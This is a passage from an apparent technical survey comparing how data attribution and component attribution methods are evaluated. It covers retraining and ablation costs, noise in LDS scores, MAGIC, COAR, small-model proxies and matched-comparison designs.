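A change in behaviour has very little time to affect the data in two rounds. For a learning rate that falls over time, Liu and colleagues proved that the second term's relative size over $H$ later rounds is at most $e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha}-1$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, this limit is 18% for two rounds but 121% for a thousand, so the theorem doesn't rule out the new data mattering more than everything else in a long run. The low LDS is also hard to judge, because collecting new data adds randomness to the measured results, and without a noise ceiling we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the method.

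## What it costs to find out the true effect

An ablation needs only one run of the finished model, whereas a change to the training data can require retraining from scratch. The compute needed for each measurement limits how many interventions a test can include, and so how much anyone should trust the score. Few researchers have enough compute to estimate a noise ceiling for a large model.

### The price of one measurement

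A forward pass runs a model on an example to get its output. Training on the example takes about three times as much computation, because it also requires computing the gradients, which takes about twice as much as the forward pass. Vary and colleagues retrain a small classifier on random halves of CIFAR-10, showing it 25,000 photographs 24 times each. Each retraining takes about as much computation as 3 × 25,000 × 24 = 1.8 million forward passes, enough to test 1.8 million ablations on one photograph.

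For a language model, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Suppose a model has a billion parameters and trains on 20 billion tokens, following a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes $6\times10^9\times2\times10^{10}=1.2\times10^{20}$ operations, while one forward pass on a 500-token prompt takes $10^{12}$. Retraining the model once therefore takes as much compute as 120 million ablations that each need one forward pass. Many developers train models of this size on far more text, which widens the gap.

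The table converts this into time on one A100, a common data-centre chip. Ilyas and colleagues measured the 17-second figure. The other figures are rough estimates that assume the chip runs the language model at 40% of its top speed and each training step uses a million tokens.

| Intervention | What has to run | Small classifier | Billion-parameter language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate some components | One forward pass | 0.01 milliseconds | 8 milliseconds |
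| Change a step 100 steps before the end | 100 training steps | 1.5 seconds | 80 minutes |
| Change a step halfway through | Half the run | 8.5 seconds | 5.6 days |
| Change the training data | The whole run | 17 seconds | 11 days |

The two middle rows assume that someone saved the model's state at the right step. Otherwise the replay has to start from the beginning.

These ratios overstate ablation's advantage when there are many test examples. Running a retrained model on every test example adds almost nothing to the compute used to train it, whereas an ablated model needs a new forward pass for each example. Fitting COAR with 50,000 ablations for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10 takes 500 million forward passes, about as much compute as 280 retrainings if the two networks are of similar size. That is still about a thousandth of the compute needed for the 300,000 retrainings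 behind the original datamodels.

### Fitting scores or only checking them

Shah and colleagues fitted COAR to between 50,000 and 200,000 ablations per model. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 1.5 million models on a tenth of the data each, 750,000 on a fifth, 300,000 on half and 600,000 on three-quarters. Including the models they trained on a second image dataset, the total was about four million. This was feasible because a machine with eight A100s can train 40,000 of the half-data models in a day.

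At the rates in the table, 300,000 retrainings of the billion-parameter language model would take one A100 about 9,000 years, while 100,000 ablations on one prompt would take 13 minutes. Researchers can therefore fit component attribution scores directly to ground truth, even for large models. For data attribution in such models, they have to calculate the scores from gradients and use the few retrainings they can run to check them.

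These checks vary widely in size. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses 50 subsets, and Liu and colleagues used 100 for their simulated robots. For GPT-2, *Bergson* uses 400 retrained models, and Vary and colleagues used 400 subsets with 20 seeds each, for 8,000 fine-tuning runs in total. Lee and colleagues had only 12 retrained models for each check of their full-run scores.

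### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a method's forecasts have no relation at all to the measured outputs. With $m$ subsets, the rank correlation for one test example will still differ from zero by chance, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m-1}}.$$

When the true correlation is near zero, the standard error of the measured correlation is about 0.30 with 12 subsets, 0.15 with 48 and 0.07 with 200. A correlation of 0.4 is weak evidence that a method works if it comes from 12 subsets, but strong evidence if it comes from 200. The error is much smaller when the true correlation is close to 1, so even a small test can confirm an excellent method. Confirming a mediocre score, which is typical of methods for large models, takes many subsets.

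Researchers usually average over many test examples, and it is tempting to treat each as a separate experiment. If they were separate, averaging over $Q$ of them would divide the standard error by $\sqrt Q$. But they all share the same retrained models. If one run happens to produce a better model, it will probably do better on many test examples at once, and Vary and colleagues point out that training noise is correlated across test examples for this reason. If $c$ is the average correlation between the errors for two test examples, the average score has a variance of

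$$\frac{1}{m-1}\Big(c+\frac{1-c}{Q}\Big).$$

Adding test examples shrinks only the second term. For a method with no predictive power, $c$ for a pair of test examples is roughly the correlation between their forecasts times the correlation between their measured outputs. The table gives standard errors for an average over 200 test examples. Both correlations are 0.1 in the third column, as they might be for varied photographs, and 0.8 in the fourth, as they might be for similar arithmetic problems.

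| Subsets | One test example | 200 varied examples ($c=0.01$) | 200 similar examples ($c=0.64$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 48 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

With similar examples, 200 of them are hardly better than one. Only more retrained models would help.

The error ranges in *Bergson* suggest that averaging over documents reduces error much more for some methods than for others. The test used 50 documents and 400 retrained models. If the documents' errors were independent, the 95% range for a method with no predictive power would be about ±0.014. EK-FAC scored 0.26 with a range of ±0.015, so averaging helped almost as much as it could. SOURCE approximates differentiation through the training run by dividing the run into a few segments. It scored 0.39 with a range of ±0.039, about what five independent documents would give. Perhaps SOURCE's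 forecasts for different documents are more alike than EK-FAC's.

Averaging also can't remove an error that has the same direction for every test example. Training noise pulls every correlation towards zero, and so does having few subsets. Vary and colleagues use a classical result for the second effect. If $\rho$ is the true Spearman correlation, the expected measured value is

$$\rho+\frac{3(\tau-\rho)}{m+1},$$

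where $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs that forecast and measurement put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For normally distributed quantities with a $\rho$ of 0.48, $\tau$ is 0.33. The measured score will then be too low by 0.09 on average with 4 subsets, by 0.03 with 12 and by 0.004 with 100.

Both effects can be corrected. On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 test photographs, Vary and colleagues found that correcting for the small number of subsets made 32 subsets as accurate as 96 without the correction. Even four subsets, with 40 retrainings on each, came within about 3% of the score from all 300. So averaging over thousands of varied photographs works well once the shared bias is removed.

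To correct for training noise, they retrain twice on each subset, estimate the noise from the difference between the two results, and subtract its contribution. This reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. According to their error bounds, cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about 100 times as many retrainings with this correction and about 1,000 times as many with plain averaging.

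### The cost of running the method itself

Producing the scores takes additional compute. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute for each test example as training the model does. TRAK and EK-FAC do most of their work once, by processing the gradients of all the training examples, and can then reuse the results. For a single CIFAR-10 photograph, MAGIC was 20 to 100 times faster than either. But the compute for TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant as test examples are added, while MAGIC's grows in proportion, so MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 test examples. Scoring the 2,000 photographs of Vary and colleagues with MAGIC would take as much compute as 6,000 to 10,000 training runs, compared with the 12,000 retrainings they used as ground truth.

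Researchers usually improve the less compute-intensive methods by averaging over several trained models, which adds training time, scoring time and parameter storage. Instead of training every model separately, Deng and colleagues (2024) made several variants of one trained model, either by randomly switching off parts of it (dropout) or by training small add-on sets of parameters (LoRA). This reduced training time by up to 80%, scoring time by up to 60% and storage by up to 80%, with similar LDS results.

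MAGIC saves only some of the training states to limit storage. For the billion-parameter model, one saved state, including Adam's averages, takes about 12 gigabytes, so saving all 20,000 steps would take 240 terabytes. The *Bergson* software offers a version of MAGIC that saves a number of states proportional to the square root of the number of steps, here about 140 states or 1.7 terabytes.

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed sketched metadifferentiation, which uses each of MAGIC's backward passes through training for several test examples at once. The exact scores form a matrix $Y$, with one row per test example and one column per training example. MAGIC normally computes one row per pass. Because differentiation is linear, a pass can instead compute any weighted sum of rows, $z^{\top}Y$, if it starts from the same weighted sum of the test examples' gradients. For instance,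 one pass could give each training photograph's average influence on ten fox photographs. After $B$ passes, the method estimates every row as the closest combination of the $B$ measured sums. Finding those combinations takes an additional forward calculation for each pass.

The best weights depend on the purpose. To minimize the squared error in recovering $Y$, MAGE concentrates on the test examples with the largest scores. The LDS counts every test example equally, so SPELL gives more weight to rows with small scores. The table shows the LDS for 500 test examples when 1% of the training data is removed.

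| Method | Backward passes | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| One test example per pass | 50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Best 50 combinations, chosen using the exact scores | 50 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

SPELL is clearly better than using 50 passes on 50 single examples, but with a tenth of the passes it keeps less than half of the LDS. The last row suggests that better weights wouldn't help much. The 500 test examples depend on the training data in too many different ways for 50 combinations to capture. Approximating the full matrix closely doesn't guarantee a high LDS either. With 100 passes on the classifier, MAGE's error was only 16% of the size of the full matrix, yet its LDS was 0.34.

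### Cheaper ground truth

The most common way to reduce the compute is to test only fine-tuning. Every run starts from the same pretrained model, so each retraining is short, and it is also less noisy. For the classifier trained from scratch, Vary and colleagues estimated that the variance between seeds was 3.4 times the variance due to the data. For fine-tuned GPT-2, they estimated 0.4 times. Reaching a noise ceiling of 0.95 would take about 32 runs per subset for the classifier and four for GPT-2. However, nothing the model learned in pretraining can receive a score. Replaying a short window of training likewise leaves everything before the window without a score. The MAGIC scores that predicted 100 steps well also failed over a whole run.

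A researcher can also make one targeted prediction and test it with very few runs. *Bergson* fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on text that included biology relevant to weapons, then used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This is good evidence that the top of the ranking contains influential tokens, but it can't show whether the scores predict the effect of removing any other set.

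Retraining a small model in place of the large one also saves computation. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on ten collections of text and compared their losses on six test sets. The smaller model in the table has 57 million parameters and used 175 times less computation than the larger one, which has 760 million. The figures show how much of the variation in the large model's loss across training collections a straight-line fit to the small model's loss explains.

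| Test set | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 99% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 99% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 97% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 97% |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 89% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 65% |

The small models were useful even on some tasks where they answered no better than chance, because their losses still rose and fell with those of the large model. A 40-million-parameter model, which used 370 times less computation, did noticeably worse on SQuAD and TriviaQA. These experiments compared whole collections, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, so they don't show that removing a few documents would affect both models alike.

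Khaddaj and colleagues tested that finer question on image classifiers by using TRAK scores computed on small networks to predict the outputs of the largest one. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks 1,000 times smaller. But 0.21 is already low, so TRAK's own errors and the training noise could hide most of the difference between what the small and large networks learn from each example. With a more accurate method, the LDS might fall much more. Khaddaj and colleagues also say that better methods could behave differently.

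As a result, most of the evidence for using a data attribution method on a large language model comes from much smaller models. *Bergson* can compute scores for models with billions of parameters, but its LDS test used GPT-2, which has 124 million. For models too large to retrain many times, the software offers a substitute test of whether a method can find the training facts that logically imply an answer. This test needs no retraining, but a method could find the right facts and still be bad at predicting the effect of removing them.

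Removing larger groups also saves computation, because it takes fewer retrainings to distinguish their effect from training noise. Liu and colleagues used subsets of 4,096 records for this reason. Scoring groups instead of single examples lets researchers fit data attribution scores directly to ground truth. Without further assumptions, a regression needs at least as many measurements as scores, so scoring 50,000 documents individually would take at least 50,000 retrainings, while scoring 24 groups might take a hundred. The group scores don't show which documents within a group matter.

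### Removing data by switching off parts

The most radical way to save compute is to build the model so that removing data requires only an ablation. Dai and Gifford (2024) did this with image generators in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*. They trained several generators on overlapping parts of the data and averaged their outputs. To remove a source, such as an artist or a single picture, they switched off every generator trained on it.

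Suppose there are four generators, A to D, and each source goes to two of them. There are six possible pairs, so this works for six sources. Switching off A and B removes the source that went to both. The other five sources each went to C, D or both, so they all still have some influence. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of generators, reaching 705,432 with 22 generators and each source in half of them. The number of training runs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of sources, whereas measuring every removal by retraining takes one run per source.

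Dai and Gifford compared ablation with retraining. For ablation, they trained 16 generators on a set of 384 small pictures. For retraining, they trained 385 ordinary generators, one on the full set and 384 that each left out a different picture. For 1,024 generated images, they checked whether the eight pictures whose removal changed the image most included any of the eight that looked most like it. This happened 272 times with ablation and 283 times with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The similar counts are encouraging, but they don't show that the two methods picked the same pictures.

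The ablation exactly removes a source's influence from the combined model, but the result differs from retraining that model without the source. Switching off half the generators also removes part of every other source's influence, so some of the change in the image may come from those other sources. Removing several sources together is harder because it can eliminate others entirely. In the example with four generators, removing the source in A and B and the source in A and C leaves only D, so the source in B and C is lost too. Dai and Gifford consider only single removals, so their method can't supply the group removals that the LDS requires. It also can't explain an existing model, because the developer has to divide the data this way before training starts.

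## Whether scores from the three tests can be put on one scale

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured results. When Shah and colleagues ablated 5% of the filters in a ResNet-50, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65. The two experiments differ in nearly everything, including the method, so we can't conclude from these correlations that researchers can trace behaviour to training data much more accurately than to the parts of a model.

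| | MAGIC: 0.96 | COAR: 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Spearman | Pearson |
| Model output | Loss | Margin |
| Model | ResNet-9, ten classes | ResNet-50, a thousand classes |
| Size of each intervention | 500 of 50,000 photographs | 1,136 of 22,720 filters |
| Earlier interventions used for fitting | None | 100,000 |
| Noise ceiling | 1 (fixed seed) | 1 (zeroing is repeatable) |

Whether the correlation is Pearson or Spearman hardly matters, since for jointly normal quantities a Pearson correlation of 0.65 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.63. The noise ceilings are equal, but only because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the seed. If they had used fresh seeds, the ceiling for 1% removals would be about 0.11, given the seed noise that Vary and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10.

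The choice of output can matter more. With two labels, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. Raising the margin from 1 to 3 lowers the loss by 0.26, while raising it from 3 to 5 lowers the loss by only 0.04. So effects that add up exactly on the margin can't also add up exactly on the loss.

The size of the intervention may matter most. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.78 when Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the data, and COAR scored 0.74 with 10% of the filters ablated. With these published figures, the gap is 0.04 instead of 0.31. This comparison isn't fair either, because the two interventions may disturb a classifier by very different amounts.

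### A matched comparison

A fairer test would start with one trained classifier and one output, such as the margin on the fox photograph. For the data method, the experimenter would retrain with the original seed, so that both methods are tested on the same model.

Next, the experimenter matches the interventions by their effect. This means measuring the standard deviation of the margin over random removals of photographs, doing the same for random ablations of filters, and adjusting the two shares until the standard deviations agree. Without this step, the method with the smaller interventions has an advantage, because a curve looks straighter over a short range. Suppose the output depends on the size of a disturbance as $x+\tfrac12x^2$, and $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The best straight line then explains a share

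$$\frac{1}{1+s^2/2}$$

of the variation. This is 98% when $s$ is 0.2 and 67% when $s$ is 1. In terms of correlation, the score falls from 0.99 to 0.82 although the function is the same.

Each method's scores should also be built for the kind of intervention used in the test. Dhawan computed every attribution for the fly model three times and got almost identical results, so random variation in the attributions doesn't explain the poor scores for mismatched ablations. Arora and colleagues trained a version of their method on a random mixture of two tasks, ablating the low-ranked components and ablating the top-ranked ones. On the standard benchmark, which ablates only the low-ranked components, this version did worse than one trained only on that task.

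The methods should then get the same number of measurements for fitting. Heidari and colleagues did this within data attribution by giving every datamodel the same measured subsets and tuning each on separate validation subsets. On their task with 24 groups, their tensor networks predicted better with 512 measurements than the other datamodels did with 1,024, so switching to tensor networks helped more than doubling the number of measurements.

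Equal budgets still favour whichever method has fewer scores to estimate. *ProxySPEX* deals with a similar problem when scoring the words of texts of different lengths. It uses between 2 and 8 times $n\log_2 n$ measurements for a text with $n$ words. This rule of thumb is based on the theory of recovering sparse signals. In the matched test it would be simpler to divide the photographs and the filters into the same number of groups.

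The experimenter should report the error in the output's own units, here points of margin. Ablations may lower the average margin as well as spread the margins out, and a correlation ignores the change in the average. COAR fits a constant that absorbs this change, whereas MAGIC's forecast starts from the original model's output. The experimenter should therefore fit a constant for both methods or for neither.

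The last step is to allow for noise. Let $E$ be the mean squared error, $V$ the variance of the measured outputs and $N$ the part of that variance due to noise. The share of attainable variance explained is

$$A=1-\frac{E-N}{V-N}.$$

$A$ is 1 for a perfect forecast of the average result and 0 for forecasting the overall average every time. Unlike a correlation, it falls when the forecasts have the right order but the wrong size.

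### The order of two methods can reverse

This example illustrates the whole procedure with invented numbers. A data method's predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the measured margins when an experimenter removes 1% of the photographs. A component method's predictions have a correlation of 0.70 when the experimenter ablates 5% of the filters. The margin has a standard deviation of 0.10 across the removals and 0.90 across the ablations.

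The experimenter divides both the photographs and the filters into 1,000 groups, and now removes 20% of the photographs and ablates 1% of the filters so that the standard deviation is 0.40 in both cases. Each method gets 5,000 measured interventions for fitting and has to predict the results of 500 new ones. Repeating an ablation gives a slightly different margin because the replacement values come from randomly chosen photographs, whereas repeating a retraining with a fixed seed gives the same margin.

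| | Data method | Component method |
|---|---|---|
| Variance caused by the intervention | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Variance caused by noise | 0 | 0.02 |
| Mean squared error | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Typical error, in points of margin | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Share of attainable variance explained | 50% | 75% |

The data method scored higher in the original tests, but the component method now scores higher. Allowing for noise explains only a small part of the reversal, since the component method would still lead by 67% to 50% without it. The rest comes mainly from matching the size of the interventions.

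The methods' ranking could reverse again at another intervention size. At a standard deviation of 0.10, the data method's correlation of 0.95 means it explains about 90% of the variance, if its forecasts are correctly scaled. The component method might do better or worse than that on ablations of one or two filters. A fair comparison would therefore plot $A$ for both methods over a range of intervention sizes.

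Nobody seems to have run this comparison, although it is feasible for a small classifier. At the training speed that Ilyas and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10, the 5,500 retrainings would take less than two days on one A100.

*ProxySPEX* comes closest to a common scale, because it uses one method for both training examples and attention heads. It defines accuracy as $1-E/V$, which equals $A$ when there is no noise. But it doesn't provide two scores that a reader could compare, because the output it predicts is the margin on one photograph in the data experiment and the model's accuracy on a set of history questions in the attention-head experiment. It also presents the interactions between photographs as examples, and judges the interactions between heads by how well they guide pruning.

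Trajectory attribution fits into the same scheme, but leaving one photograph out of one training step barely changes the margin. To reach a standard deviation of 0.40, the experimenter would have to leave many photographs out of many steps, which would increasingly resemble removing data. Leaving out every use of a photograph while keeping the other batches unchanged is the same as removing it from the data. Data and trajectory methods could therefore share a test set of retrained models, some missing whole photographs and others missing single uses.

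### What matching cannot remove

Training on a random 99% of the photographs produces a classifier that the developers could easily have made, but setting 5% of a classifier's filters to zero may produce one that no training run would, because training would have adjusted the other filters to compensate. This difference remains even if both interventions produce the same spread in the margin. A component method may score badly because it can't predict how a damaged network fails, and that failure may have little to do with how the intact network identifies a fox.

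Adding the effects of data and components doesn't give a complete explanation either. Suppose the forty mislabelled foxes cause the mistake entirely by changing one filter. Retraining without them raises the margin by 2, and setting the filter to zero also raises it by 2. Doing both raises it by only 2, not the 4 that adding the separate effects would give. Assigning half of the mistake to the data and half to the filter would also be wrong, because the photographs had their effect through the filter.

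For small changes, the chain rule makes the relation exact. Let $w_i$ be the weight of training example $i$, $\theta_c$ the final parameters of component $c$, and $f$ the model output. If the components together contain all the parameters, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}=\sum_c\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_c}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta_c}{\partial w_i}.$$

Suppose a small network's "dog" score is $3a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the parameters of two filters. Including one mislabelled photograph of a fox in the training data raises $a$ by 0.2 and lowers $b$ by 0.1. The photograph adds 0.6 to the score through the first filter and subtracts 0.1 through the second, for a total of 0.5. If $a$ is 2, setting it to zero lowers the score by 6. That 6 includes contributions from the filter's initial value and from all the other photographs, so although the 0.5 and the 6 are in the same units,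 they aren't shares of one total.

The individual terms of the sum are still useful. They form a table with a row for each training example and a column for each component. Each row adds up to the example's total effect. The sum of a column isn't the effect of ablating that component, because ablation is a different intervention from changing the training data.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) builds a related table of susceptibilities. Each entry measures how a component responds when a piece of text becomes slightly more common in the data, and is calculated from how the component and the prediction of that text fluctuate together. Standard matrix methods can then match patterns in the text to groups of components. In a language model with 3 million parameters, *Structural Inference* (2025) matched repeated sequences to the attention heads that continue them. The table connects data and components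 directly, but it describes responses to very small changes, so it may not predict the effect of removing a lot of data or completely ablating a component.

### Experiments that connect data and components

The heads that continue repeated sequences are called induction heads. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B". Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training data that produces them. They used an influence function with two changes. The output is a score $m_h$ for how well head $h$ does its job, and the calculation includes only the head's own parameters $\theta_h$:

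$$-\nabla_{\theta_h}\ell(z)^{\top}H_h^{-1}\nabla_{\theta_h}m_h$$

Here $z$ is a piece of training text and $H_h$ is an approximate Hessian for those parameters. They calculated this score for all the text in the stretch of training where induction heads form, in four Pythia language models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Then they repeated that stretch with the original settings, data order and seeds. In some runs they left the highest-scoring text, up to 10% of the total, out of the updates, and in others they duplicated it.

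Leaving out the high-scoring text delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating it made them form sooner. Leaving out or duplicating random text had little effect. Much of the high-scoring text was highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings. But the heads eventually reached similar strength in all the runs, and in one experiment they kept developing with 95% of the text left out. The high-scoring text therefore affects when the heads form but isn't necessary for them to form.

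Chen, Luo and Pan also measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than over the first 50. In-context learning improved when the induction heads became stronger and got worse when they became weaker. The researchers call this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but accept that another factor could explain it. For example, repetitive text could improve in-context learning through other parts of the model. Ablating the induction heads in models trained with and without the extra text would test this. If ablation removes the difference between the models' in-context learning, the text probably had its effect through those heads.

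This is still data attribution, with a component's behaviour as the output. It compares top-ranked text with random text, so it doesn't measure how well the scores predict the effects of arbitrary removals. It also doesn't compare data scores with component scores. Restricting the calculation to the head's own parameters leaves out indirect effects. An induction head relies on an earlier head that records which token came before, so text that strengthens the earlier head can help the induction head too. Chen, Luo and Pan considered adding up influence along the whole path, but expected this to add a lot of noise and mix direct and indirect effects.

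Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, split the effect of a training example in another way. They studied when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request. They extracted 75 recurring patterns, called features, from the model's internal activity, including one that responds to stereotypes about protected groups. They then fitted a regression that predicts the tendency to refuse from these features, took one training step on each of 200 examples, and calculated how the regression's weights would change. An example can change the weights by altering the features or by altering the tendency to refuse while the features stay the same.

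The regression is a poor substitute for the model. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always giving the more common answer. On a balanced set of harmful requests, it beat that baseline by more, with 63.9% against 50%. Retraining without examples whose main effect fell on unintended features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all the examples. This suggests the scores can help choose data. The retraining doesn't test the division into two routes, because that would require intervening on the features as well.

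Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, come nearest to measuring both interventions on one scale. They compared two ways of producing a language model that lacks certain knowledge: training without the relevant text, and setting some of the parameters to zero after training. For the second, they reserved a small share of the parameters for the unwanted subject, and text labelled as being on that subject could change only those. On some of the other text, they trained the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, so it learned to work without them. Zeroing them after training is therefore much less unnatural than zeroing filters in a finished classifier.

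One study trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology by reserving some parameters for that knowledge and later setting them to zero. At any given loss on general topics, the ablated model had a higher loss on biology than models trained without the biology articles. Articles with other labels also contain some biology, which filtering leaves in the training data. Some of what the model learns from those articles probably ends up in the reserved parameters and is removed with them. The two interventions therefore remove different knowledge, even though both target biology.

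In a smaller experiment, they converted the effect of ablation into an amount of training data. They trained ordinary models on English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish text, and recorded the Spanish loss for each amount. Then they trained a model with reserved parameters, leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After ablation, its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. One could do the same for the fox classifier by finding how many photographs to remove to change the margin as much as an ablation does.

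The equal losses may exaggerate how much Spanish the ablation removed. An ablated model can have a very high loss because it gives the relevant words extremely low probabilities, even if it retains some knowledge of how to use them. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main comparisons by adjusting the probabilities before measuring the loss, but not in the conversion to tokens. For Wikipedia, they also measured how quickly further training restored the knowledge of biology. This took 350 steps for the ablated model and 325 or 350 for the filtered models, depending on how strict the filter was, so the interventions were similar on this measure too. The experiment offers a possible unit for comparing attribution methods, but it doesn't test any of them, because it measures the results of interventions without forecasting them.

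### Shared techniques and different meanings

Zhang and colleagues argue that data attribution, component attribution and feature attribution should form one field. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, such as pixels or words. All three use the same basic techniques: changing something and measuring the result, calculating gradients, and fitting a linear approximation, as datamodels and COAR do. Zhang and colleagues also point out that researchers evaluate all three in similar ways, by testing counterfactuals, trying the scores on practical tasks, or asking people to judge them. They suggest carrying methods from one area to another, such as using second derivatives for component attribution.

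They classify trajectory methods, including TracIn and SGD-influence, as data attribution. This makes sense for evaluation, because experimenters test both kinds of method by repeating training. But merging the scores can hide opposite effects, like those of the two uses of example A in the one-parameter model. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* recommends stating separately what the intervention changes, what happens to the later training data, and which result to measure. Researchers who do this can use one category for both kinds of method without confusing their scores.

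Zhang and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that the areas have done well separately and should stay separate. A developer who wants a smaller training set may compare data attribution with other ways of selecting data, and one who wants a smaller model may compare component attribution with other ways of pruning. A common scale would add little for these purposes, because neither developer needs to know whether 0.96 for data is better than 0.65 for components.

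Another objection is that the communities use the same words differently. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four meanings of "mechanistic" in research on language models. It can refer to explanations in terms of causes inside the model, any study of a model's internals, work by one particular community, or research on interpreting AI in general. They trace the confusion to two communities that studied similar questions with similar methods, often without knowing each other's work. Zhang and colleagues say the essay supports unification, though it appears to be an objection. However, the essay is about one word and its history, and doesn't discuss whether attribution scores are comparable.

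A faithfulness score of 0.8 can mean different things. In circuit research, it usually means that a circuit preserves 80% of the model's performance in one ablation. In *ProxySPEX*, it means that a predictor explains 80% of the variation across many interventions.

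## Predictors that score well without explaining anything

A predictor can "explain" 80% of the variation in an output, in the statistical sense, and still leave its user with no understanding of that output. The prediction test measures only accuracy, so a predictor that nobody can follow scores the same as an equally accurate one that can be stated in one sentence.

The extreme case is the trivial predictor, which runs the experiment itself. Shah and colleagues set it aside because they want a simple function that people can interpret, whereas Guu and colleagues object mainly that it is slow. Guu and colleagues also prefer an interpretable structure, but only if it doesn't reduce accuracy. By that rule, an opaque simulator would rank above a clear one that was slightly less accurate.

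### Predicting without looking inside

Simfluence needs only a record of which examples each past run used and how the loss changed, not the model's weights or gradients. Guu and colleagues point out that the same simulator could work for anything that takes in examples one after another, including a language model that learns from examples in its prompt. COAR's regression likewise receives only a list of the components that were turned off and the resulting output.

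People can still interpret the output of both methods. For example, Simfluence's multipliers and added amounts can show that one photograph halves the loss while another barely changes it. This explains the result in terms of the data but not how the network turned the photographs into an answer. For many questions about data, that explanation may be enough.

A predictor that is itself a large neural network is harder to defend. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to state the result of activation patching, an ablation that replaces a value inside a network with the corresponding value from another input. For example, they ran a target model on a prompt asking which country Paris is the capital of. They overwrote the model's internal values at one word, across a quarter of the layers, with an average taken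 from the same prompt about Rome. They then recorded whether the most likely answer changed, and to what.

A second model, the explainer, received the Paris prompt, the position and layers of the patch, and the inserted value, which Li and colleagues fed in as if it were a word. It learned to write sentences such as "the most likely output would change to Italy". Each prompt listed the possible answers. Most patches don't change the answer, so an explainer could have scored well by always predicting no change. To prevent this, Li and colleagues chose patches so that about half changed the answer.

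The table shows how often the explainer got the whole result right. The "other model" is Llama when the target is Qwen, and vice versa.

| Explainer | Target: Qwen3-8B | Target: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of the target | 64.0% | 48.6% |
| The same, trained without the layers | 65.0% | 49.7% |
| The same, trained without the position | 63.9% | 47.3% |
| The same, trained without the inserted value | 59.9% | 45.2% |
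| The other model, trained | 54.1% | 41.7% |
| Untrained copy of the target | 5.0% | 3.2% |

Each model learned to explain itself better than the other model learned to explain it, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. Withholding the layers or the position reduced performance little or not at all, probably because both can be inferred from the inserted value. Li and colleagues trained another model that, given the prompt and the value, could identify the layers and the position 98.7% of the time.

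When the explainer is given the prompt and the location of the patch but not the inserted value, it loses only three or four points and still does better than the other model does with all the information. So most of a model's advantage in explaining itself can't come from reading the inserted value. A simpler possibility is that the explainer can predict the target's normal answer because, as a copy of the target, it would give the same one. Part of the score would then come from running a copy of the model, which is the trivial predictor again.

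The choice of patches also left some shortcuts for predictors. In the training data for Llama, patching the original answer's place in the list of options changed the output in 1,266 of 1,318 cases when the patch was in the second quarter of the layers, but in only 16 of 149 cases when it was in the last quarter. A rule that used only the patch's location could therefore predict a change for every case in the first group and no change for every case in the second, and would be right 96% and 89% of the time.

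Nobody can inspect an explainer with eight billion parameters and see the reasons for its predictions. It probably saves no computation here either, because it is as large as the target, and getting the inserted value already requires running the target on the Rome prompt. The approach is more useful where the usual procedure is slow, such as finding a description of what activates a part of the network. Li and colleagues present the explainer's answers as a complement to other methods, and say people must check them with more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high.

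### Can simple methods predict retraining?

BM25, a formula from search engines, is much simpler than data attribution methods but can be hard for them to outperform. It scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model, so its scores would be the same for a trained model and for one with random parameters. They therefore can't explain what a particular model learned.

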